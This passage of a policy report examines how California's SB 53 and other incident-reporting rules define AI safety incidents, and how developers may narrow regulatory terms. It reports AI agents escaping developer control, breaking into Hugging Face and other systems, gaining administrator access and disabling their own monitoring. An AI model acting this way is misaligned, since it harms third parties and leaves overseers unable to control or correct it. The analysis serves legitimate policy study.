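OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. That same month, agents that Reuters later tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website, which the public didn't learn about until September. If the law had required developers to report any loss of control they discovered, even if no one was injured, the state might have heard about the problem weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI would have had to recognise the activity as a loss of control, and the company says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face contacted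 it.

According to Xinhua's report on the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to California's investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Voluntary disclosure worked much less well for the other incidents than for the attack that another company had already noticed.

Officials had to ask for information that a reporting rule might have given them. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced a demand from 15 states on 3 August. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena later that month, and California served one on 30 September. The METR and Redwood investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. It covered 18 days, and the investigators agreed not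 to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

### OpenAI's proposed wording

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Constantin reports that its proposed definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

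This is wider than the existing law because it doesn't require an injury or a billion dollars in damage, and the word "could" seems to cover failed attacks. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet it.

But the definition fits that break-in rather too closely. It requires a third party, so it would leave out a model that attacked only its own developer. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI itself, gaining administrator-level access to critical internal systems. The definition also requires confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that took over a public website or used someone else's computers without permission. It would not cover an agent that switched off its own monitoring either, though that is arguably the most useful warning a regulator could get. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had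 been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Critics focused on the cost to competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports the view that the request could help OpenAI keep its lead, because large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than smaller ones. OpenAI said that its new security measures had come at "great cost". The objection is fair when applied to compulsory monitoring, which takes engineers and a good deal of computing, but weak when applied to a wider reporting duty, since writing a short report takes little work once a company knows what has happened. California could widen the reporting duty without requiring monitoring, though a company that doesn't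 monitor its models will have less to report.

### The lawsuit

In his lawsuit of 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The suit's caption cites two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance provisions cover interference with rights a community shares. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

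Neither law has a compute threshold or a list of qualifying incidents. To prove a public nuisance, the state doesn't have to show that 50 people died or that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state can also ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 provides for fines but, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out, doesn't require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that the company has identified.

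The general laws also have drawbacks. At $2,500 per violation, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. Developers also can't look up in advance which escapes amount to a nuisance. Above all, a lawsuit comes after the event, while incident reports are meant to give the state some warning. SB 53 may still matter in the case, because California courts let plaintiffs use the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a finding that OpenAI had made them wouldn't require a critical safety incident.

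### How other rules define an incident

The final text of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, defined a safety incident more broadly, as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A model acting without a user's request could qualify, and so could a critical failure of the developer's controls. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) notes. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the attack increased the risk of a critical harm.

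New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, but the state replaced that approach with California's language in March 2026.

| Rule | What must be reported | Must harm have happened? | Deadline | July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | No | 72 hours | Probably covered |
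| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Yes, except under the deception clause | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Not covered, according to the state |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Critical harm, or listed events that show an increased risk of it | No | 72 hours | Probably would have qualified |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Critical safety incidents, following California | As in California | 72 hours | Same difficulty as in California |
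| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, but a serious breach is enough | 5 days for a serious breach | Probably covered, at least for the released model |

Illinois also requires incident reports, according to AEI, and Ziosi and colleagues count its law among those that SB 53 inspired. If Illinois copied SB 53's harm conditions as well as its compute threshold, its law has the same gap. The outside evaluations it requires might partly make up for this, because an evaluator could find an escape that the developer had no duty to report.

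The European code comes closest to describing what happened. It puts cyberattacks and the theft of model weights in their own category, sets a five-day deadline for a first report, and asks companies to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. Freshfields notes that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also much broader than California's, since it includes harm to fundamental rights. However, the Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers its unreleased model, and a regulator could reply that an attack on a real company meets the real-world exception. Whether a model is on the market could therefore matter under the EU Act, although it made little difference under California's rule.

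### Drift, or a gap from the first day?

The gap in the definition existed when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so this isn't drift. The same attack on that day would have failed the same tests. Nobody had amended the definition by July, and there is no sign that officials had narrowed their reading of it.

The legislature doesn't seem to have chosen this gap, either. When it exempted small companies, it acknowledged that their models might become dangerous later, but it made no similar acknowledgment about escapes that injure no one. Its findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers, and describe incident reports as a way to keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events". An attack by hundreds of uncontrolled agents is surely a high-risk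 event, but the definition mostly covers severe ones.

Industry pressure may be part of the reason. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law had been weakened after lobbying by technology companies. The move from SB 1047's test of increased risk to SB 53's test of actual injury fits that account, though it doesn't show that anyone lobbied for that wording.

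The number of events that the law's definition left out grew in 2026. When the governor signed the law, models escaping from their developers were mostly a prediction, so excluding harmless escapes seemed to leave out very little. By November 2026, OpenAI alone had admitted to more than 80 losses of control.

A spokesperson for the governor defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated". But the yearly review covers only the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the Office of Emergency Services has no power to widen the definition of an incident by regulation. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the office's own reading, that summary would leave out the Hugging Face attack. In November 2025, eight months before the attack, ARI had warned that a federal version of the law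 would need an agency able to adjust which incidents companies must report. It was less worried about California, whose legislature can amend its laws fairly quickly.

California may now change the rule. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Removing the injury condition would be the simplest fix, but the Office of Emergency Services is right that not every security lapse should be reported to it. SB 1047's test of increased risk would filter out trivial cases, but each developer would decide first what counts as an increase.

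If an amendment changed only the rule's harm conditions, its compute threshold would matter more. After the July attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. If any of those models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the amended rule could cover OpenAI's break-in but still miss some of Anthropic's.

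## Do developers game these terms, and how could anyone tell?

The gap in California's incident rule came from its drafters, but developers can also create gaps. A developer can relabel its product, interpret a rule to exclude the product, redesign the product so that it no longer meets the definition, or change the rule before it applies.

Four decisions that AI companies made in 2025 each look like one of these moves: OpenAI's descriptions of two of its models, Google's handling of one release, and Anthropic's edit to its security standard. There is no public evidence that any of the companies acted to escape a duty. There also seems to be no documented case of a developer redesigning a model to stay under a compute threshold. All four decisions concerned voluntary promises, but most of these moves would also work under a statute.

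### Relabelling: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 with a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish alongside a model. In the card, OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4.5 its largest language model and, in the same sentence, "not a frontier model". It explained that GPT-4.5 brought no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's earlier reasoning models and scored below them on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

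The label did not change what OpenAI published that time. The card covered refusals, hallucinations, bias and dangerous capabilities, and two outside groups tested the model. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI had removed the sentence from the card by the time it published its launch post.

In April, OpenAI used the same words to explain why it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, though it said the model beat some of its existing ones, particularly at programming. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

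The innocent explanation is fairly good. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's argument that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models two days after GPT-4.1, and its *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that neither reached the High threshold in any tracked category. If the stronger models fell short of High, GPT-4.1 very probably did too. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI also pointed out that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or new ways of interacting with a model.

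But this argument applies only to dangerous capabilities, and a system card covers more than those. A less capable model can be easier to jailbreak, which means using a prompt to get around its safeguards. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reported a test that uses the most effective tenth of known jailbreaks. The reasoning model o1 scored 0.87 for safety, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.34. Like GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so the o3 card was a poor guide to how easily GPT-4.1 could be jailbroken.

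The label also depended on a comparison that OpenAI chose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and both OpenAI models would almost certainly have met that definition. SB 53 uses training compute instead of performance, so OpenAI's largest model at the time would have been the most likely to qualify. The card gives no compute figure, so it is unknown whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

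(Companies that call a partly released model "open" relabel in the other direction, to gain an exemption.)

### Reinterpreting the text: Google's "experimental" release

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. It called the model "experimental" and published no safety report. Google had signed the Seoul commitments, in which developers promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, be open about the results, and explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the testing. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had accepted a similar duty to report under a G7 code of conduct.

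On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, explained why Google had not yet published a model card, its version of a system card. According to TIME, she said an experimental release is a limited one that lets the company collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch. She said Google had already run the safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch. On this reading, Google did not yet have a duty to publish it.

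The first model card came out 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added details of specific tests and concluded that the model had improved significantly, but not yet dangerously, in areas including hacking. Fortune reported that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. It argues that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever the company calls it. The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model. Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI",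 the government's AI Security Institute, "and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March.

Google had used the experimental category before this model. According to a footnote to the list in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company released the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". This supports the innocent explanation, but it also exposes a weakness in the practice, because a model that never reaches a production launch might never need a report.

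The March release wasn't limited in any ordinary sense, either. Days before Doshi's explanation, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap."

Even so, the late report is hard to call a clear breach. The commitments set no deadline for publication, which is presumably why the letter's signatories ask for one. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper to the letter, accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It makes a stronger charge about the promise to explain the role of outsiders, and that charge seems right. Google did not name its outside testers until about five months after the release. It had launched the final version long before then, so no reading of "experimental"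 excuses the delay.

California's law leaves room for the same argument. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, but its definition of "deploy" leaves out making a model available to others mainly in order to develop or evaluate it. A company could describe a free trial that collects feedback as evaluation. With hundreds of millions of users the argument would be weak, but with ten thousand invited programmers it might succeed. (OpenAI's reading of its own misalignment clause for GPT-5.3-Codex was another disputed interpretation of this kind.)

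### Changing the product: the loopholes in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. At the time, no known model had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so the paper was describing what developers could do, not what any had done.

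| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | The extra training may not count towards the total | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reuse | Has a new "student" model learn from an existing "teacher" | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover the student whenever its teacher is over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
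| Expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains those | 20% to 76% less training compute | Lower the threshold by half, or by about four-fifths to be cautious |
| Inference | Lets the model compute for longer on each request | 100 to 1,000 times more computing per request replaces about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent amount to the training total |

The 15 per cent figure comes from a scaling formula, in which a model's loss (its error at predicting text) falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Loss varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos treat a fall of 2 per cent as the smallest improvement that anyone could reliably detect. The extra compute needed for that is

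0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent more, which they round up. The aim is to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, from retraining in disguise.

SB 53, which came later, counts all fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25, about 13 per cent more. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model in California. Under the 15 per cent rule, the fine-tuning wouldn't count and the model would stay below the threshold. California's version is easier to apply and harder to exploit. Its drawback is that it also counts training that only makes a model safer, though that rarely takes enough compute to matter.

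Reuse is the more serious loophole. It includes distillation and "kickstarting", in which a student model learns from a teacher model but can go on to surpass it. In one study that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, a kickstarted model matched one trained from scratch in almost ten times fewer training steps.

They also describe an "incognito" teacher, a very large model that a developer trains but never releases. The developer uses it to teach a smaller model, which stays below the threshold and goes on sale. Under SB 53, training the teacher still makes the company a frontier developer, but the company can release the smaller model without a transparency report.

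Covering any student model whose teacher was over the threshold would close that gap, and New York's deleted distillation clause did something similar. But a developer may distil a rival's model without knowing how much compute the rival used. Lowering the threshold tenfold for every student would avoid this problem but would probably cover too many models. Tenfold is the upper end of the compute savings from distillation. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving.

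The inference remedy is the hardest to apply. A model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per request. If its developer raised that to 10^14, the model might perform like one trained with 10^26 operations, so the proposal would treat it as one. But customers often choose how long a model works on a question, so the model's legal status could depend on a setting. Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that many developers would use this technique to avoid a threshold, since it makes every answer more expensive.

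All four techniques save money or improve the product, so developers would use them even if no threshold existed. A distilled model just below 10^26 is therefore weak evidence of gaming. Stronger evidence would be a design that cost more or worked worse, and whose only advantage was legal. Chip makers, for example, have redesigned products to fit within export limits, and outsiders could see this because chip makers publish their specifications.

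Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is also what an outsider would see if the company were avoiding the law's threshold. But Anthropic campaigned that year for a threshold ten times lower, which a company trying to stay outside the law would be unlikely to do.

### Changing the rule: Anthropic's footnote

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrowed standard.

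The previous text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that the standard covers. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also excludes every "sophisticated" insider, a term it defines by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The main text still lists employees among the covered threats, but the footnote removes those best placed to steal the weights.

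Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its public log of changes. It gave a reason for each of the two capabilities that required level 3 security. The first was helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic argued that stolen weights were not a large part of that danger. The second was automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and Anthropic argued that this risk didn't depend on theft.

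The first argument is reasonable for amateurs, who are unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer. But the standard still covers organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that doesn't protect its weights against trusted employees may not be well protected against someone who has stolen a trusted employee's password. The second argument is weaker, since a rival laboratory or a government would have good reason to steal a model that could automate research.

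How much the edit mattered depends on how many people it excluded, which outsiders don't know. "Minor" is a fair description if twenty engineers could get access to those systems, but not if most of the technical staff could.

The timing has a plausible innocent explanation. A company about to certify that it meets a standard has to read the standard closely, perhaps for the first time since writing it. Anthropic may have noticed then that it had promised protection against nearly all its own staff, including those who need the weights for their work, a promise few companies could keep. It had also adopted level 3 for Opus 4 only as a precaution. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and acknowledged that it was still improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Security therefore rose in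 May 2025 compared with earlier models, but by less than Anthropic had promised in the old text.

On the other hand, the policy already allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance if the company wasn't ready. If Anthropic fell short of the old wording, editing the footnote made it compliant without those measures. No public evidence shows that it fell short.

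Anthropic had handled an earlier change better. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the testing interval to six months. Readers could see the missed deadline and judge whether the new one was an improvement. In its May 2025 log entry, the company didn't say whether it had met the requirement under the old wording.

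Strictly speaking, this was a redefinition rather than avoidance, because Anthropic changed the text openly and published a marked-up copy. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at the time that Anthropic had also dropped an early promise about defining its next safety level, level 4. The version history didn't highlight that change, and readers had to find it in a linked document. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and explain material changes to their frameworks, but it doesn't prevent a company from loosening a standard the week before a model has to meet it.

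### Telling avoidance from an honest change

The timing of a change is the evidence people notice first, but it is weaker than it looks. Companies reread their rules when the rules are about to apply, so they tend to make honest corrections and convenient ones at about the same time. Knowing that a company gains from a change doesn't help much either, because a narrower duty nearly always benefits the company.

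Consistency is a more useful test, and outsiders can often check it. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" but still published a full system card for it. It then gave the same description as its reason for not publishing one for GPT-4.1, which is evidence that it wasn't following a settled rule. Google was more consistent, since it had already treated Gemini 2.0 Pro as experimental.

A decision's effect on risk matters whatever the motive. OpenAI probably withheld little about catastrophic risk, and more about everyday failures, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google's own tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't dangerous, but the public had to trust Google on this for the first weeks. Of the four decisions, only Anthropic's edit lowered a required safeguard.

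Intent is a matter for internal records, and the records to look for differ from case to case:

| Case | Would point to an honest decision | Would point to avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | A written rule, older than the model, on which releases get a system card | A finished card or bad test results that OpenAI held back |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A launch plan with limits on access and a date for the safety report | Internal documents that treat 25 March as the real launch |
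| A model trained just under a threshold | A budget or a shortage of chips that explains the size of the run | A larger run that the engineers preferred and the lawyers advised against |
| Anthropic's footnote | An assessment showing that the company met the old wording | A failed assessment shortly before the edit |

### Why private compute figures make detection hard

Economists detect one kind of tax avoidance by looking for bunching. If a tax rises sharply at a certain income and unusually many people report earning just under it, some of them are probably adjusting their income or their returns. In principle, a regulator could look for the same pattern in AI, such as many models at 9 × 10^25 operations and hardly any at 1.1 × 10^26.

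That would take accurate figures, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that estimates for many models aren't public. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations could appear to have taken 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Distillation makes the estimates worse, because a student model scores higher than its compute would suggest. Even perfect figures might not be conclusive, since only a few companies train models this large and a cluster of three or four could easily be chance.

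A developer whose models all stay below California's threshold has nothing to file under SB 53, so the state has no document to check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the law trusts companies to disclose evidence while government bodies verify it. They call for stronger verification, but a regulator can't verify a figure that developers don't have to report.

### What audits and whistleblowers could reveal

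An auditor with access to a company's records could answer many of these questions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff and see how a company allocates its computing, trains its models and makes safety decisions. Computing records would reveal an unreleased teacher model. Minutes and drafts could reveal why a company changed a definition. The proposal covers the whole company, not only the products it sells. Otherwise, a developer could choose which models the auditor looks at.

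The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that leading developers aim for the second in the near term, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them less reliant on company statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, auditors could more easily catch a careless company or confirm an honest one's account than expose a company that was hiding something.

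Employees may already know whether their company is gaming a term. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, staff could report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But that officer also proposed changes to the policy and made judgment calls about what it meant, so an employee who objected to the new footnote might have been complaining to the person who proposed it. In early 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something breaks the policy. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also had a section on outside review of the company's risk reports.

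SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Staying outside a legal definition is usually neither, so an engineer who learned that the company had cut a training run short to stay under 10^26 operations would have no violation to report. If the company had never crossed that threshold, it wouldn't be a frontier developer, and these protections wouldn't apply to its staff.

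## What happened to other technical terms that took on legal force?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI developer is gaming a term, because the laws are new and the records that would show it are private. Other fields have longer and more public histories. Governments have attached legal consequences to "gain-of-function" research, the "autonomous vehicle", the speed of advanced chips and the weight of Japanese cars. In each case, people changed their behavior in response and officials tried to fix the rule. These cases are unusually well documented, mostly because something went wrong, so they can't show how common drift is.

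### Gain-of-function research

In genetics, a gain-of-function change is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Engineering a bacterium to make insulin would qualify. Gounder (2026) points out in *Fauci hearing fact-check* that most such work is routine and harmless.

The phrase "gain-of-function" entered policy because of two experiments that became public in 2011, in which laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch team engineered three mutations, passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, and concluded that as few as five mutations might be enough for airborne spread. The Dutch virus spread less readily than pandemic H1N1 flu and killed none of the ferrets that caught it through the air, although high doses put straight into the windpipe were lethal. Officials first called this work "dual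 use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that somebody could misuse. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, did not apply the "gain-of-function" label until November 2012.

Two years later, in October 2014, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research. The opening sentence of its statement (U.S. Government, 2014) describes this research as any work that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. The wording of the pause itself is much narrower, withholding new funding from projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route.

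Even the narrower wording left scientists unsure whether it covered their work. Viruses mutate all the time, and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that it was hard to say how much deliberate mutation would make a more dangerous virus "reasonably anticipated". The government said funding officers and researchers would decide grant by grant. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 universities telling them to stop the work. Years later, according to Gounder, the Congressional Research Service could not establish with certainty which of the 36 projects first identified had paused.

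The definition has changed repeatedly since then:

| Date | Term | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Gain-of-function research | Work reasonably anticipated to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route | No new federal funding |
| January 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Laboratory-enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Special review before funding |
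| May 2024 | Pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | A lower bar for spread and severity, plus work that defeats existing immunity | Special review, but the policy never took effect |
| May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible | Suspension |
| July 2026 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if it could seriously harm society | Ban on federal funding |

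The 2017 category came from the government's biosecurity advisory board, which had concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. The new guidance from HHS, the US health department, dropped the phrase "gain-of-function" and excluded some work based on its purpose. If researchers made a pathogen more transmissible or virulent during surveillance or vaccine development, the result does not count as enhanced under the guidance. Two laboratories could therefore produce the same virus and only one would need a review.

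#### The 2021 Senate dispute

On 20 July 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious-disease institute, of lying to Congress by denying that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul relied on a 2017 paper from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers had replaced the spike protein of a bat coronavirus called WIV1, the part that attaches to cells, with spikes from other bat viruses. They tried to make eight of these hybrids, and two infected human cells in a dish, according to FactCheck.org's *Fauci and Paul, Round 2* (2021).

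Paul and Fauci were using different definitions of gain-of-function research. Paul quoted the chemist Richard Ebright, who argued that making new SARS-like viruses able to infect human cells matched the work that the government had paused in 2014 (reproduced in Reason's *Is Anthony Fauci Lying About NIH Funding of Wuhan Lab Research?*). Fauci replied that qualified staff had judged the research not to be gain-of-function. The NIH said it had never approved gain-of-function research on coronaviruses that would have made them more transmissible or lethal "for humans", but the 2014 pause, which was still in force when the Wuhan laboratory did the work, referred more broadly to mammals.

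Neither side's definition settles the matter without a baseline. WIV1 could already infect human cells, so a hybrid that could do the same had not clearly gained anything compared with WIV1. Compared with the natural viruses that supplied the spikes, it might have. The coronavirus researcher Stanley Perlman told FactCheck.org that viruses made this way are almost always weaker, and that growing well in a dish doesn't make a virus more infectious for people. (None of this bears on the origin of COVID-19. The viruses in the paper were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to be its source.)

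That October the NIH told Congress about another experiment under the same grant, in which mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with WIV1. It described the result as unexpected and said the work fell outside the 2017 category because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. Both statements can be true, because the rules depended on what reviewers expected before the experiment. But a senator who saw sicker mice was bound to find the answer evasive. Gounder rates Paul's complaint about a convenient technical definition as partly verified. She finds that a narrow definition did apply, but that it came from a White House process and the advisory board, not Fauci's institute.

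#### From too narrow to very broad

The 2017 category applied to few projects in practice. The Government Accountability Office found that only four went up for department-level review in seven and a half years. The reviewers modified three, and the fourth got no funding. In January 2023 the advisory board called the definitions "too narrow", though the low count could also mean that dangerous proposals were rare. The definitions required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The board wanted a moderate level of either to be enough, and it wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines.

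The White House adopted these changes in May 2024, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the final rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's controls as too weak, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new policy was clearer and more specific than the old one, and gave it an A minus.

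President Trump replaced the 2024 policy by executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start. The order revived the old phrase as "dangerous gain-of-function research". In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH told researchers that the order's definitions superseded the 2024 policy, and in June it began suspending projects that met those definitions. Experts had already warned that the order's wording was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

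In the first reviews, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases listed the projects that might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed those they judged did not. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said they had made that assessment "inappropriately". Its principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The advocacy organisation Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and reported that the NIH had flagged another 172. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but the 2014 pause was not aimed at research on it. In this episode, the meaning of the term depended less on its wording than on whether scientific staff were allowed to apply it.

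The permanent replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived ten months after its deadline. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or stable, changing which hosts it infects, and giving it resistance to useful treatments. "Potential" cases can go ahead only after an independent body has confirmed that they don't meet the definition. The policy calls this a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It does not ban purely computational work, such as designing a new organism with software, unless a foreign entity on a government list is involved.

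Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He favours strict controls, so he isn't objecting to regulation itself. The microbiology society ASM told CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, that the government should invest in doing such research safely instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat illness. The policy's effect depends largely on guidance that agencies were due to issue by mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had set its own requirements.

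Gounder counts six changes to the official wording in thirteen years. It began as a label for two alarming experiments, narrowed to a category that covered four projects, and then widened to include tuberculosis research. Some of the changes corrected faults, but no version was applied to enough cases over a long enough period for anyone to learn where its boundary should be.

The closest AI term is "dangerous capability". Both terms describe something that might cause harm, so somebody has to judge it before the harm occurs, and both need a baseline. OpenAI measures how much its models help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Virologists similarly have to specify which virus a hybrid is more dangerous than.

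AI differs from virus research in two ways. Developers can test a model directly on many dangerous tasks, even if they can't stage the final attack, whereas nobody can ethically test whether a virus spreads between people. The US government also funds most of the virus research it wants to control, so it can write the definition and enforce it by withholding funding, but AI companies write their own definitions and fund their own work.

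That difference also affects who has to report what. Under the 2026 policy, scientists must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Scientists who falsely answer no can lose federal funding for up to five years. SB 53 does not require anyone to submit a negative answer that could be audited.

### Autonomous vehicles

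Engineers had a better starting point with cars. In 2014 the professional body SAE International published a scale of driving automation, which regulators in many countries have since adopted:

- **Level 0:** the person drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the car controls either steering or speed.
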